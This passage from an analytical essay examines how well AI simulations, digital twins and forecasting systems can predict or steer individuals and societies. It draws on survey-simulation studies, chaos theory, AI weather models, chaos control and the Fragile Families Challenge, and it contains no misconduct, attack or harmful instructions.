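Random answers get 63%, so a figure such as 75% means little by itself. Using hundreds of answers about a person improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model with no personal information, and by 0.002 over using 14 demographic facts. The second gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

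The extra information improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using the example of two demographically similar people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on feeling a lack of control. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still wrong by one point, but the second pair's answers are in the right order.

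Ranking people by their twins' scores has some commercial value even at a correlation of 0.2. If a company selected the tenth of the population whose twins scored highest on interest in a product, and the scores followed a bell curve, those people's own interest would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the population mean. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. That difference could make a mailing to a million households profitable, but a correlation of 0.2 would give the owner almost no help in predicting what one named organiser will do next week.

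Park's group reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. Almost everyone disapproves of theft more strongly than of lateness, so a model that predicts only this shared pattern will correlate well with most people's answers to those two questions without identifying which people are unusual. The interview-based twins may still be better than the questionnaire-based ones. Peng and colleagues could not check this because the data from the 2024 study are not public. They also could not tell how much of the test the interviews had already covered.

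Using a newer model made little difference to the accuracy of digital twins. Peng and colleagues ran their main test with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but they also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better overall than plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232. In the forecasting contests, by contrast, better models brought large gains within a year. This suggests that skill at reasoning about events does not automatically make a model good at impersonating people.

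The twins' errors were also systematic. Compared with their originals, they trusted other people more, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also tended to answer correctly when a question had a correct answer. A government that tested an automated benefits system on such a population would probably overestimate how well real citizens would receive the system and understand its rules.

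### Averages, groups and elections

A simulation can be wrong about most individuals and still get the population average right, if the errors cancel. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average scores were close to those of a large American election survey, but the relationships between people's traits and their opinions were not. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found that the models also misrepresented how one belief goes with another. Anyone planning a campaign or a crackdown would need these relationships to predict who else will object when one group does.

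Even the averages are reliable only on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll was off by about 2 percentage points on those questions and by as much as 12.8 on newer ones. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) notes that the company's first test came within four points on frequently asked political questions, but that the errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached thirty.

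An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 55% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates support a new tax, and the two groups are the same size. A model that predicts 65% and 35% gets the overall figure of 50% right but is wrong by ten points about each group. Someone who ignored education and guessed 50% for both groups would be wrong by only five points.

Real models do fail in this way. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models answered for groups defined by traits such as age, income and race. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's average for every group. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues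 found a similar pattern by education and income, even though their twins were given hundreds of answers from the person each one represented.

The Pew Research Center published its own comparison in September 2026. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. In Verasight's Senate test, however, synthetic voters understated group differences. Ratto found that differences were exaggerated on some topics and understated on others. A user could correct a consistent exaggeration by shrinking every difference, but no single correction will work when the direction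 of the error changes from topic to topic.

Verasight's Senate test is the most useful of these for judging prediction because the company ran the model before the elections took place. It used a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 to simulate voters in 14 competitive races and froze the forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 elections. The forecasts of the margin between the two parties had a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic forecasts were right about the winner in nine races, and the polling averages were right in ten.

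Verasight sells surveys of real people and has a commercial interest in this result, though the result is fairly favourable to the synthetic voters. Both methods leaned too far towards the Republicans, the synthetic voters by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. The squared error is the square of that average lean plus the variation around it, so removing the lean leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6 points, for the synthetic voters and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5, for the polls. With 14 races, that difference could easily be luck. But the synthetic voters relied heavily on data from real ones. Verasight had matched its table of voters to the 2024 election results and to fresh survey data on party loyalty, so it is hard to say how much the language model added. The model did worst on young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose party loyalties are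 the least useful for predicting their votes.

For the argument about power, simulations' lack of variety may matter more than an error of a few points in an election forecast. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The Pew Research Center had also warned in May that AI estimates understate disagreement. This may do no harm when estimating an average, but it could be disastrous when predicting a protest, since protests depend on a small and unusual minority. For example, if willingness to protest in a city of a million follows a bell curve and the most willing 1% will take to the streets, there will be 10,000 demonstrators. In a simulated population with the right average but only 70% of the real spread, about 450 people would cross the same threshold, so a government relying on the simulation would prepare for only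 a few hundred.

Respondents answer alone in all these tests, so the results give no evidence about what happens when thousands of agents influence one another. A simulated society may be inaccurate even if each simulated person is accurate when tested alone.

### Known results and untried actions

Language models are trained on many surveys and psychology papers, along with commentary on their findings. When a synthetic population reproduces a famous result, that result may come from the training data. Peng and colleagues found a clear case involving the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Their digital twins of real people showed a strong default effect on a classic version of the experiment but none on a new version.

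A vendor's demonstration on old polls is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test uses unpublished results, as Verasight did with the Senate and Peng and colleagues did in many of their studies. Even that isn't enough for a user who wants to know what an action will do.

Take the government that wants to raise fuel prices, and suppose that 60% of the public approves of it today. In one simulated population, most supporters approve because life is affordable, and the price rise cuts approval to 45%. In another they approve out of party loyalty, and approval falls only to 58%. Both populations match today's survey perfectly. In symbols, the effect of the price rise is

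average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

where Y(0) is each person's approval without the rise and Y(1) is the same person's approval with it. Today's survey measures only the second average. The first has to come from the model's assumptions about why people approve, and any number of models can agree about today and disagree about that.

Past price rises would help to choose between the two populations if they happened in similar conditions. For the same reason, the evidence on known experiments has some value. Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which language models correctly predicted the direction of experimental effects but tended to overstate their size. A model that has learned from thousands of experiments might predict the result of a new one of the same sort fairly well. In the original Twin-2K-500 study, though, twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects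 found in people.

The CVS project is a much easier case for simulation than the arrest of an organiser. A company can use its twins to narrow fifty possible reminders down to five, send each of the five to a random group of real patients, and see which group is best at taking its medicine. A mistake in the simulation does little harm, and the company can use the trial data to improve the simulation. A government can't arrest the same organiser in a random half of the country, so it has to rely more heavily on a simulation that it has fewer chances to check.

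An owner does not have to simulate individual people to predict how a population will react. Verasight describes synthetic samples as "predictions, not measurements of public opinion", and a forecaster can make such a prediction directly by estimating how many people will object to the price rise. The poor results for digital twins are therefore evidence against one method, but they do not show how well a good forecasting system would do on the same questions with access to polls, news and the history of earlier price rises.

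### What better data could fix

More simulated people will not help much. The expected squared error of a simulated poll is roughly

bias² + σ²/n

where n is the number of respondents and σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Only the second term shrinks as the population grows. On a question that divides people evenly, 500 independent respondents leave a chance error of about 2.2 percentage points and 5,000 leave 0.7. If the model is biased by 12 points, the total error falls from 12.2 to 12.0. Verasight found no improvement when it went from 500 agents to 5,000, as this formula would lead one to expect. For the average answer to a question, Peng and colleagues put the typical error of their whole population of twins at about what one would get from asking ten real people.

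Poor accuracy for particular groups looks easier to fix. If simulations are less accurate for poorer people and minorities because they wrote less of the text that models learn from, interviewing and surveying more of them should help. Training on people's actual mistakes might produce simulated citizens who forget rules and misread forms. Attempts so far have been discouraging but narrow. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur, a model trained specifically on human behaviour, and it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it builds on a weaker model. They also found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked nearly as well as the full 128,000. Most of the text evidently added little to the twins' accuracy, so longer interviews alone may not improve them.

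Reactions to new events are harder to simulate. Verasight gave its synthetic respondents live news, but that did not help. An article can supply the fact that a minister has resigned, but the model still has to predict how a retired miner will react. New surveys would provide the answer, but the system's owner would then be asking real people again. StatSocial tracks what people do, which might be quicker than surveys if the behaviour it records is related to the question.

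Some error in predicting individuals will remain no matter what data is collected, because people change their minds and contradict themselves. More records of ordinary life also wouldn't reveal the effect of an untried action, since they would only describe more accurately how people behave under current conditions, such as today's fuel price.

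## Chaos and how far ahead anyone can see

Another limit on prediction is that in some systems even a nearly perfect record of today gives no useful forecast of next month. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence without this limit. It would know the position and motion of every particle in the universe and use Newton's laws to work out the entire past and future. Laplace thought human minds would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, but he saw astronomy as a faint image of it.

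Gershenson (*Facing Complexity*, 2011) objects that Laplace's demon's model of the universe would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The bigger problem for people who build forecasting systems is that even an approximate demon may be of little use, because small errors in its knowledge of the present can grow into large errors in its predictions.

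### Why small errors become large ones

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error in measuring the starting state, δ(t) is the error in the forecast after time t, and e is about 2.718. The rate λ, or Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast errors grow. Let Δ be the error at which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. The time it takes to reach Δ is the prediction horizon:

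T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly, so the forecast horizon grows much more slowly than the accuracy of the data. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. If the starting error is 1% of Δ, the horizon is about 13 days. Data a thousand times more accurate extend it to about 33 days, because the smaller error takes about ten doublings, or 20 days, to grow to 1% of Δ. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, a 2017 paper, cautions that λ strictly describes infinitely small errors over infinitely long times, so the formula is approximate for real measurements.

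*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a simple system in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disk's curved surface at slightly different angles, so they leave further apart. Each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 5, which is twice the spacing of the disks divided by their radius. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Reducing the initial uncertainty a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces to the prediction, and quantum mechanics rules out measuring much more precisely than that.

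The formula also gives the value of better data against a rival with an equally good model. The better-informed side can see further ahead by

(1/λ) ln(δ_rival/δ_owner)

where the two δs are the starting errors of the rival and the owner. A thousandfold advantage in precision is worth about 20 hours if errors double every two hours, and about 20 years if they double every two years. The faster a system moves, the less an owner gains from better measurements. Even so, 20 days' warning that nobody else has could be worth a great deal to an army or a hedge fund.

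### A horizon that better data cannot move

In ordinary chaos the forecast horizon has no fixed maximum, since measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends it by the time the error takes to double ten times. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may have a fixed maximum. Air moves on many scales at once, with gusts inside thunderstorms and thunderstorms inside weather systems a thousand kilometres across. Errors about the smallest movements grow fastest and spoil the forecast of slightly larger movements, which spoils the forecast of larger ones still.

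Suppose, for illustration, that the last doubling of the error, from half of Δ to Δ, takes five days, and that each earlier doubling takes half as long as the one after it. However many doublings there are, they take less than ten days in total, so the horizon is always less than ten days.

| Starting error, as a share of Δ | Horizon if errors always double in two days | Horizon if smaller errors double faster |
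|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 days | 7.5 days |
| About a thousandth | 20 days | 9.99 days |
| About a millionth | 40 days | 9.99999 days |

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, from 2019, puts this in general form by letting the growth rate rise as the error shrinks. If the rate is aδ^(−β), where a and β are positive constants, the horizon becomes

T = (Δ^β − δ₀^β) / (aβ)

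Even with a starting error of almost zero, T cannot exceed Δ^β/(aβ). The invented example is the case β = 1.

Popular accounts often confuse two of Lorenz's arguments about how errors grow. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* distinguishes the chaos of his 1963 paper, in which a small error grows exponentially, from his more radical 1969 argument, in which an error at an arbitrarily small scale reaches the large scales within a finite time. Some meteorologists call the 1969 version the "real" butterfly effect.

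Studies of fluids provide some evidence for it. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) found that a finer grid reduces the starting error but also adds smaller, faster-growing errors, so beyond some point more resolution alone no longer extends the forecast. Lorenz had looked for evidence in weather records by searching for pairs of similar past states, which he called analogues, and checking how quickly each pair diverged. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) applied the same method to measurements of a turbulent flow and found the different stages of error growth that Lorenz had expected.

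### Testing the two-week limit

Weather forecasters have long assumed that nobody can predict the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead. The figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates are similar. A 2019 study calculated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

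Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, using the best available record of the atmosphere at each. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again, repeating this hundreds of times. The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, the predicted pattern of high and low pressure stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and better than chance for 33.

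No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method needs the next month's weather to find the right starting state. The adjustments also corrected for some of GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They conclude that errors about small movements of air may only weakly affect large-scale weather, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than Lorenz's argument suggests.

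Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation for this behaviour in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). AI models are trained on snapshots hours apart on a coarse grid, which omit individual gusts and clouds. A model can learn the average effect of gusts on large-scale weather without learning how errors about gusts spread to larger scales. The researchers tested this on a simplified atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on everything. Its errors also grew far more slowly than errors do in the true system.

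They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward by 24 hours or by as little as one hour. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version came much closer to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may be due to a flaw in the one-hour version, which produced unrealistic detail at the smallest scales. The experiment on the simplified atmosphere is a cleaner comparison because all its networks had the same design.

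If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, weather that is predictable far ahead inside an AI model is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is too. Vonich and Hakim did check their forecasts against real weather, but they had also used that weather to choose the starting states. Their result therefore weakens the case for a firm two-week limit but doesn't show that anyone could forecast a month ahead.

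Forecasts can improve a great deal while staying well short of the limit set by chaos. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that used to take about a decade. The model generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up to 15 days ahead, and uses them to map the probability of dangerous winds. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before reaching land. Google DeepMind has released the model for anyone to use, so it has not kept this advantage to itself.

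The history of AI weather models also shows how easily a limit on one method of prediction can be mistaken for a limit on prediction itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Current AI models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today, as Lorenz had, but neural networks don't need a close match.

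### Whether chaos limits any intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have practically unlimited abilities. They allow the AI any amount of computing power and memory and require only that it obey the laws of physics. It still can't measure anything with perfect precision, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty soon grows large enough to matter. Any skill that depends on predicting such a system in detail therefore has a low ceiling, which extra intelligence does little to raise.

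Heninger and Johnson think some things about a chaotic system can still be predicted. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on 14 June next year can still say how often it rains in June, and a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. These statistical forecasts fail if the statistics themselves shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson also note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences, no AI could predict a person's responses well enough to control that person precisely over a long period, but they say whether it does is an unsolved question.

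*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that people can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they build cities and win wars, so an inability to predict such systems can't by itself prevent an AI from doing the same or better. This is a good reply to the view that chaos makes superintelligence harmless. It doesn't refute the narrower claim by AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's pinball article, that chaos puts a low ceiling on particular skills. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay added that manipulation hardly requires a precise forecast, because people with no special intelligence manipulate each other all the time.

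The limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast matters to the argument from decisive advantage mainly because it applies to everyone. If no system can forecast a street protest more than three days ahead, the owner of the best system will know as little about the fourth day as a well-informed rival.

### Simulations without a shortcut

Some systems would be hard to predict even for someone who knew their exact state, but others allow shortcuts. For example, in a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1, a rule called rule 90 makes a cell 1 at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1 now, and 0 otherwise. Someone can find a cell's value 1,024 steps later without running all the steps, by applying the same rule to the current values of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

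Nobody has a general shortcut like this for rule 110, which differs from rule 90 in only a few entries of an eight-line table. Gershenson writes that its future state "cannot be known without actually running it", a property called computational irreducibility. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for every computer program.

Unlike chaos, irreducibility limits prediction even when the starting state is known exactly. A faster computer does help, because its owner can run the steps before the real system gets there. If societies are irreducible in this way, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, provided that the simulation starts from the right state and uses the right rules. Some questions can still be answered without running every step. In rule 110, for example, a change to one cell can't affect another cell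 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps.

### Whether societies are chaotic

A society is chaotic in the technical sense only if it follows fixed rules and amplifies small differences exponentially, though people often call politics chaotic when they mean that it is surprising. Exponential amplification seems plausible for some events, such as a bank run that starts with a single rumour. It is doubtful that societies follow fixed rules, because people learn and change the rules they live by, sometimes in response to forecasts.

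Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, describe societies and economies as less predictable than a clock but more predictable than a roll of dice. They trace this unpredictability to two sources that often occur together: chaos, and interaction between a system's parts, which can make the same stimulus fade away on one occasion and spread on another. A forecaster might therefore know that about 2% of rumours about a bank cause a run, but not be able to tell which rumours will do so.

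In road traffic, for example, Gershenson estimates that nobody can predict a car's position much more than two minutes ahead. The physics of cars is simple, but pedestrians, traffic lights and distracted drivers keep interfering, and a slight change in one car's path can affect traffic across a city. But traffic also has regularities that planners can use. Xu and colleagues describe Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower, and explain that planners who understand it can reduce congestion by finding and closing the roads responsible.

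Researchers might test a society for chaos with Lorenz's method, by finding pairs of moments when a country was in nearly the same state and measuring how fast events diverged afterward. Close matches are scarce even in weather records, and a country has far fewer comparable moments and far more relevant variables, most of which nobody recorded. If events diverged after two moments that looked similar, researchers couldn't tell whether a tiny difference had grown or a large one had gone unrecorded from the start.

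This test is easy to run on a simulated society, much as the Forecasting Research Institute reloads a saved game of *Freeciv* and changes one thing. But the result would describe the simulation, which may behave differently from the real society. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that a model that learns from coarse data can be much smoother than the system it imitates. A social simulation based on monthly polls could miss the fast events that turn a quarrel at one checkpoint into a national uprising, and its forecasts would then look more stable than they should.

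The evidence therefore supports the looser meaning of "chaotic" for societies as a whole. Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for politics, so nobody can name a political equivalent of the two-week limit. Some things within a society can also be forecast much further ahead than others. Birth records give a good forecast of the number of 18-year-olds ten years from now, while the date of the next riot may be impossible to predict even a week ahead. The government in the invented case needs forecasts of events like riots.

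### Steering without predicting

An actor can steer a system without predicting it far ahead. Heninger gives the example of pinball, where expert players catch the ball on a flipper and hit it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the part of the table where its path is unpredictable. Similarly, a government that can keep people off the streets with a curfew doesn't need to know how a midnight crowd would behave.

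A controller can also make use of chaos directly. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle with small, well-timed nudges. A textbook model of an animal population shows the idea:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum and r is the growth rate. With r = 3.9, the population varies chaotically. It would stay constant if it were exactly at its steady value, about 0.7436, but any small deviation from that value grows by a factor of about 1.9 each generation. A deviation of 0.005 exceeds 0.1 within five generations, so even a very accurate forecast soon fails.

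Suppose a controller can count the animals each generation and change the growth rate slightly. When the population happens to land 0.005 above the steady value, the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.95 for one generation. The next population is only about 0.0002 away from the steady value. The controller can then hold the population there indefinitely with even smaller corrections each generation. The population a hundred generations ahead is now easy to predict because the controller keeps it near the steady value.

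The method of Ott and colleagues does not require the system's equations, since a controller can work out from past measurements how the system responds. But the controller has to wait for the system to come close to the desired state, and noise can push it away again. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues shortened this wait in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992). They used the system's sensitivity to small disturbances to steer it quickly to a state they chose.

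Control is also difficult when a system changes faster than a controller can measure it, calculate a nudge and apply it. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) addressed this in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* by calculating the nudge one or more cycles in advance, which brings back the need for a forecast, though only a short one.

People who control a system sometimes want only to prevent the worst outcomes. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (2019) describes a controller that switches on when an extreme event is predicted to be likely, switches off afterwards, and leaves the ordinary chaos of the flow alone. A regime that wanted only to prevent uprisings could likewise ignore most of what its citizens did. But according to the paper, extreme events confined to one part of a flow could not yet be handled, and an uprising usually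 starts in one place.

### Attempts to steer the weather

Efforts to weaken real storms have a poor record. In September 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then measured a fall in the winds' energy. The American government followed up with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981 and never confirmed a reliable effect. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

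Most of this newer research uses computer simulations. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, point out that many earlier simulations gave the controller a perfect forecast of how the storm would develop without intervention. That avoids the difficulty, because the sensitivity that allows a small nudge to work also makes the storm hard to predict. In their own experiment, a simulated cyclone stood in for the real storm, and the controller had to estimate its state from imperfect measurements.

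Every hour for three days, the controller updated its estimate, ran 100 forecasts one hour ahead and chose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The storm weakened under five of the six settings tested, all except the one that restricted the interventions most. The areas treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. The interventions were still large, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by roughly 25–50%.

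The controller also had advantages that no real controller would have. It received measurements of wind, temperature and humidity from every second point of the grid, and it made its forecasts with the same computer model that generated the simulated storm. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could control an actual cyclone this way. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) proposes a faster way to calculate such interventions, but only for small changes over short periods, before chaos makes the outcome unpredictable.

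### What it would take to steer a society

In each of these examples, the controller must measure the system often, act before errors grow large, and have a local model that correctly predicts how a small intervention will change the next step. It must also keep intervening because, as another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay observed, a chaotic system stops behaving as intended once the controller loses contact with it.

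A large social media company comes close to meeting these requirements for one narrow purpose. It can measure what its users click on within seconds, change what they see almost as quickly, and learn the effect of each change by trying it on a random group. It can probably steer how much time people spend on its site without being able to predict the next election. Traffic is another favourable case. Gershenson reports that traffic lights cut waiting times by more than half when they respond to the queues in front of them, without predicting when cars will arrive.

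Nobody has this kind of control over a whole society. In Sawada and colleagues' experiment, the controller had one target number, hourly measurements and a correct model. Governments measure some things often, such as prices and phone traffic, but learn about loyalty and anger mostly from occasional polls, which people may answer dishonestly if they are afraid. A new law can take months, and by then the mood it was meant to change may have passed. The local model is the weakest part, since a government can seldom test arrests or censorship by experiment.

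Other people are also trying to steer events. Unlike the cyclone, an opposition movement can watch what the government does and compensate for it, perhaps with much simpler methods. The same commenter suggested that people could make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on chance. If the organiser's supporters chose their meeting places by rolling dice, no simulation could predict the next one, though an informer or a tracked phone could still reveal it.

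Chaos therefore hinders a government that plans a long chain of events in advance more than one that watches constantly and corrects its course. The first needs a simulation that stays accurate for months, while the second could manage with forecasts for the next few hours if it had enough cameras and informers to keep watch and enough police to act.

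## Missing data, chance and the error that remains

Forecasts about people often fail for reasons other than chaos. The forecaster may have a poor model, lack information that somebody could have collected, or be trying to predict something that depends on chance. Better methods can fix a poor model and more data can fill a gap, but neither removes chance. A company or government deciding whether to pay for more data therefore needs to know how much of its error comes from each source.

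### Why a perfect model is often wrong

Suppose a bag holds two coins that look the same. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it once. For a forecaster who can't tell the coins apart, the best forecast is a 70% chance of heads. A call of heads will be wrong 30% of the time, even though the forecaster's model of the coins is perfect.

Over many draws, three forecasters would get these average Brier scores:

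| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly assumes that both coins are fair | 50% | 0.25 |
| Has the right model but can't tell the coins apart | 70% | 0.21 |
| Has the right model and can tell them apart | 90% or 50% | 0.17 |

The wrong assumption adds 0.04 to the score, and not knowing which coin it is adds another 0.04. The remaining 0.17 comes from chance.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to split squared error:

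E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

E means the average over all cases, Y is the outcome, X is the information available and f(X) is the forecast. E[Y|X] is the average outcome among cases with the same X. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which exists because cases with the same X can turn out differently. The second term is the learning error, the gap between the forecast and E[Y|X].

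The irreducible error is 0.21 for the forecaster who can't tell the coins apart. That includes 0.04 that a closer look at the coins would remove, because the formula counts missing information and chance together.

Researchers often report a related measure called R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the overall average. Telling the coins apart gives an R² of 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19.

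### How far a link will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to forecast how often people on Twitter would share a link, using only what was known before anyone had shared it. They collected 852 million tweets that about 51 million users posted in February 2015, all with links to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. The models could use the link's website and topic, the user's followers and usual topics, and the success of earlier tweets by the same user or with the same link.

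The best model reached an R² of 0.42 on all the tweets and 0.48 on the 183 million with complete information. Information about the link hardly helped, and models that used only that information stayed below 0.05. The average success of the user's earlier tweets predicted almost as well alone as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is chance. That is plausible but not certain, because all their data might have missed the same thing, such as what else was in the news that hour.

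They then built an artificial network of 7 million users to find out how well a perfect predictor could do. In each simulated cascade, one user posted a link, and each contact of anyone who shared it had the same small chance of sharing it too, called the link's infectiousness. The researchers ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of starting user and infectiousness, 8 billion in total. Since all 1,000 began the same way, only chance could make them end differently.

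When every link was equally infectious, a predictor with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions reached an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from link to link, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious links occasionally set off huge cascades whose size depended heavily on chance. Small errors in the predictor's knowledge also greatly reduced accuracy. In one set of runs, increasing the error in the estimated infectiousness from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

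The simulated R² of 0.60 shows that a model can explain far less than all of the variation even when more information wouldn't improve its predictions. It is not a measured ceiling for Twitter, because the simulations depend on simplified assumptions about how people share things and R² gives a lot of weight to a few enormous cascades.

Martin and colleagues deliberately left out the easier task of forecasting a cascade's final size after watching it begin. A platform's owner can do this every minute, and so can a government that watches events and adjusts its actions. These forecasts would help a censor decide which posts to remove, but not a propagandist who wants to know in advance which message will spread.

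### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported in 2020. It used a study of more than 4,200 American families with a child born around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They received these outcomes for 2,121 of the families and had to predict them for the others.

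*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate machine learning, calls the results "sobering". For school grades, the best R² was 0.19, the same as for telling the two coins apart. The typical error was therefore only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. The best entries were only modestly better than an expert's simple four-variable model.

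*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. It uses the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

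Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's biological parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But this was seldom because of elaborate models, which improved the median R² by 0.01 over a model that used only one piece of information. For height, the child's sex and height at age nine relative to other children were enough to match the best model.

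### Why the predictions failed

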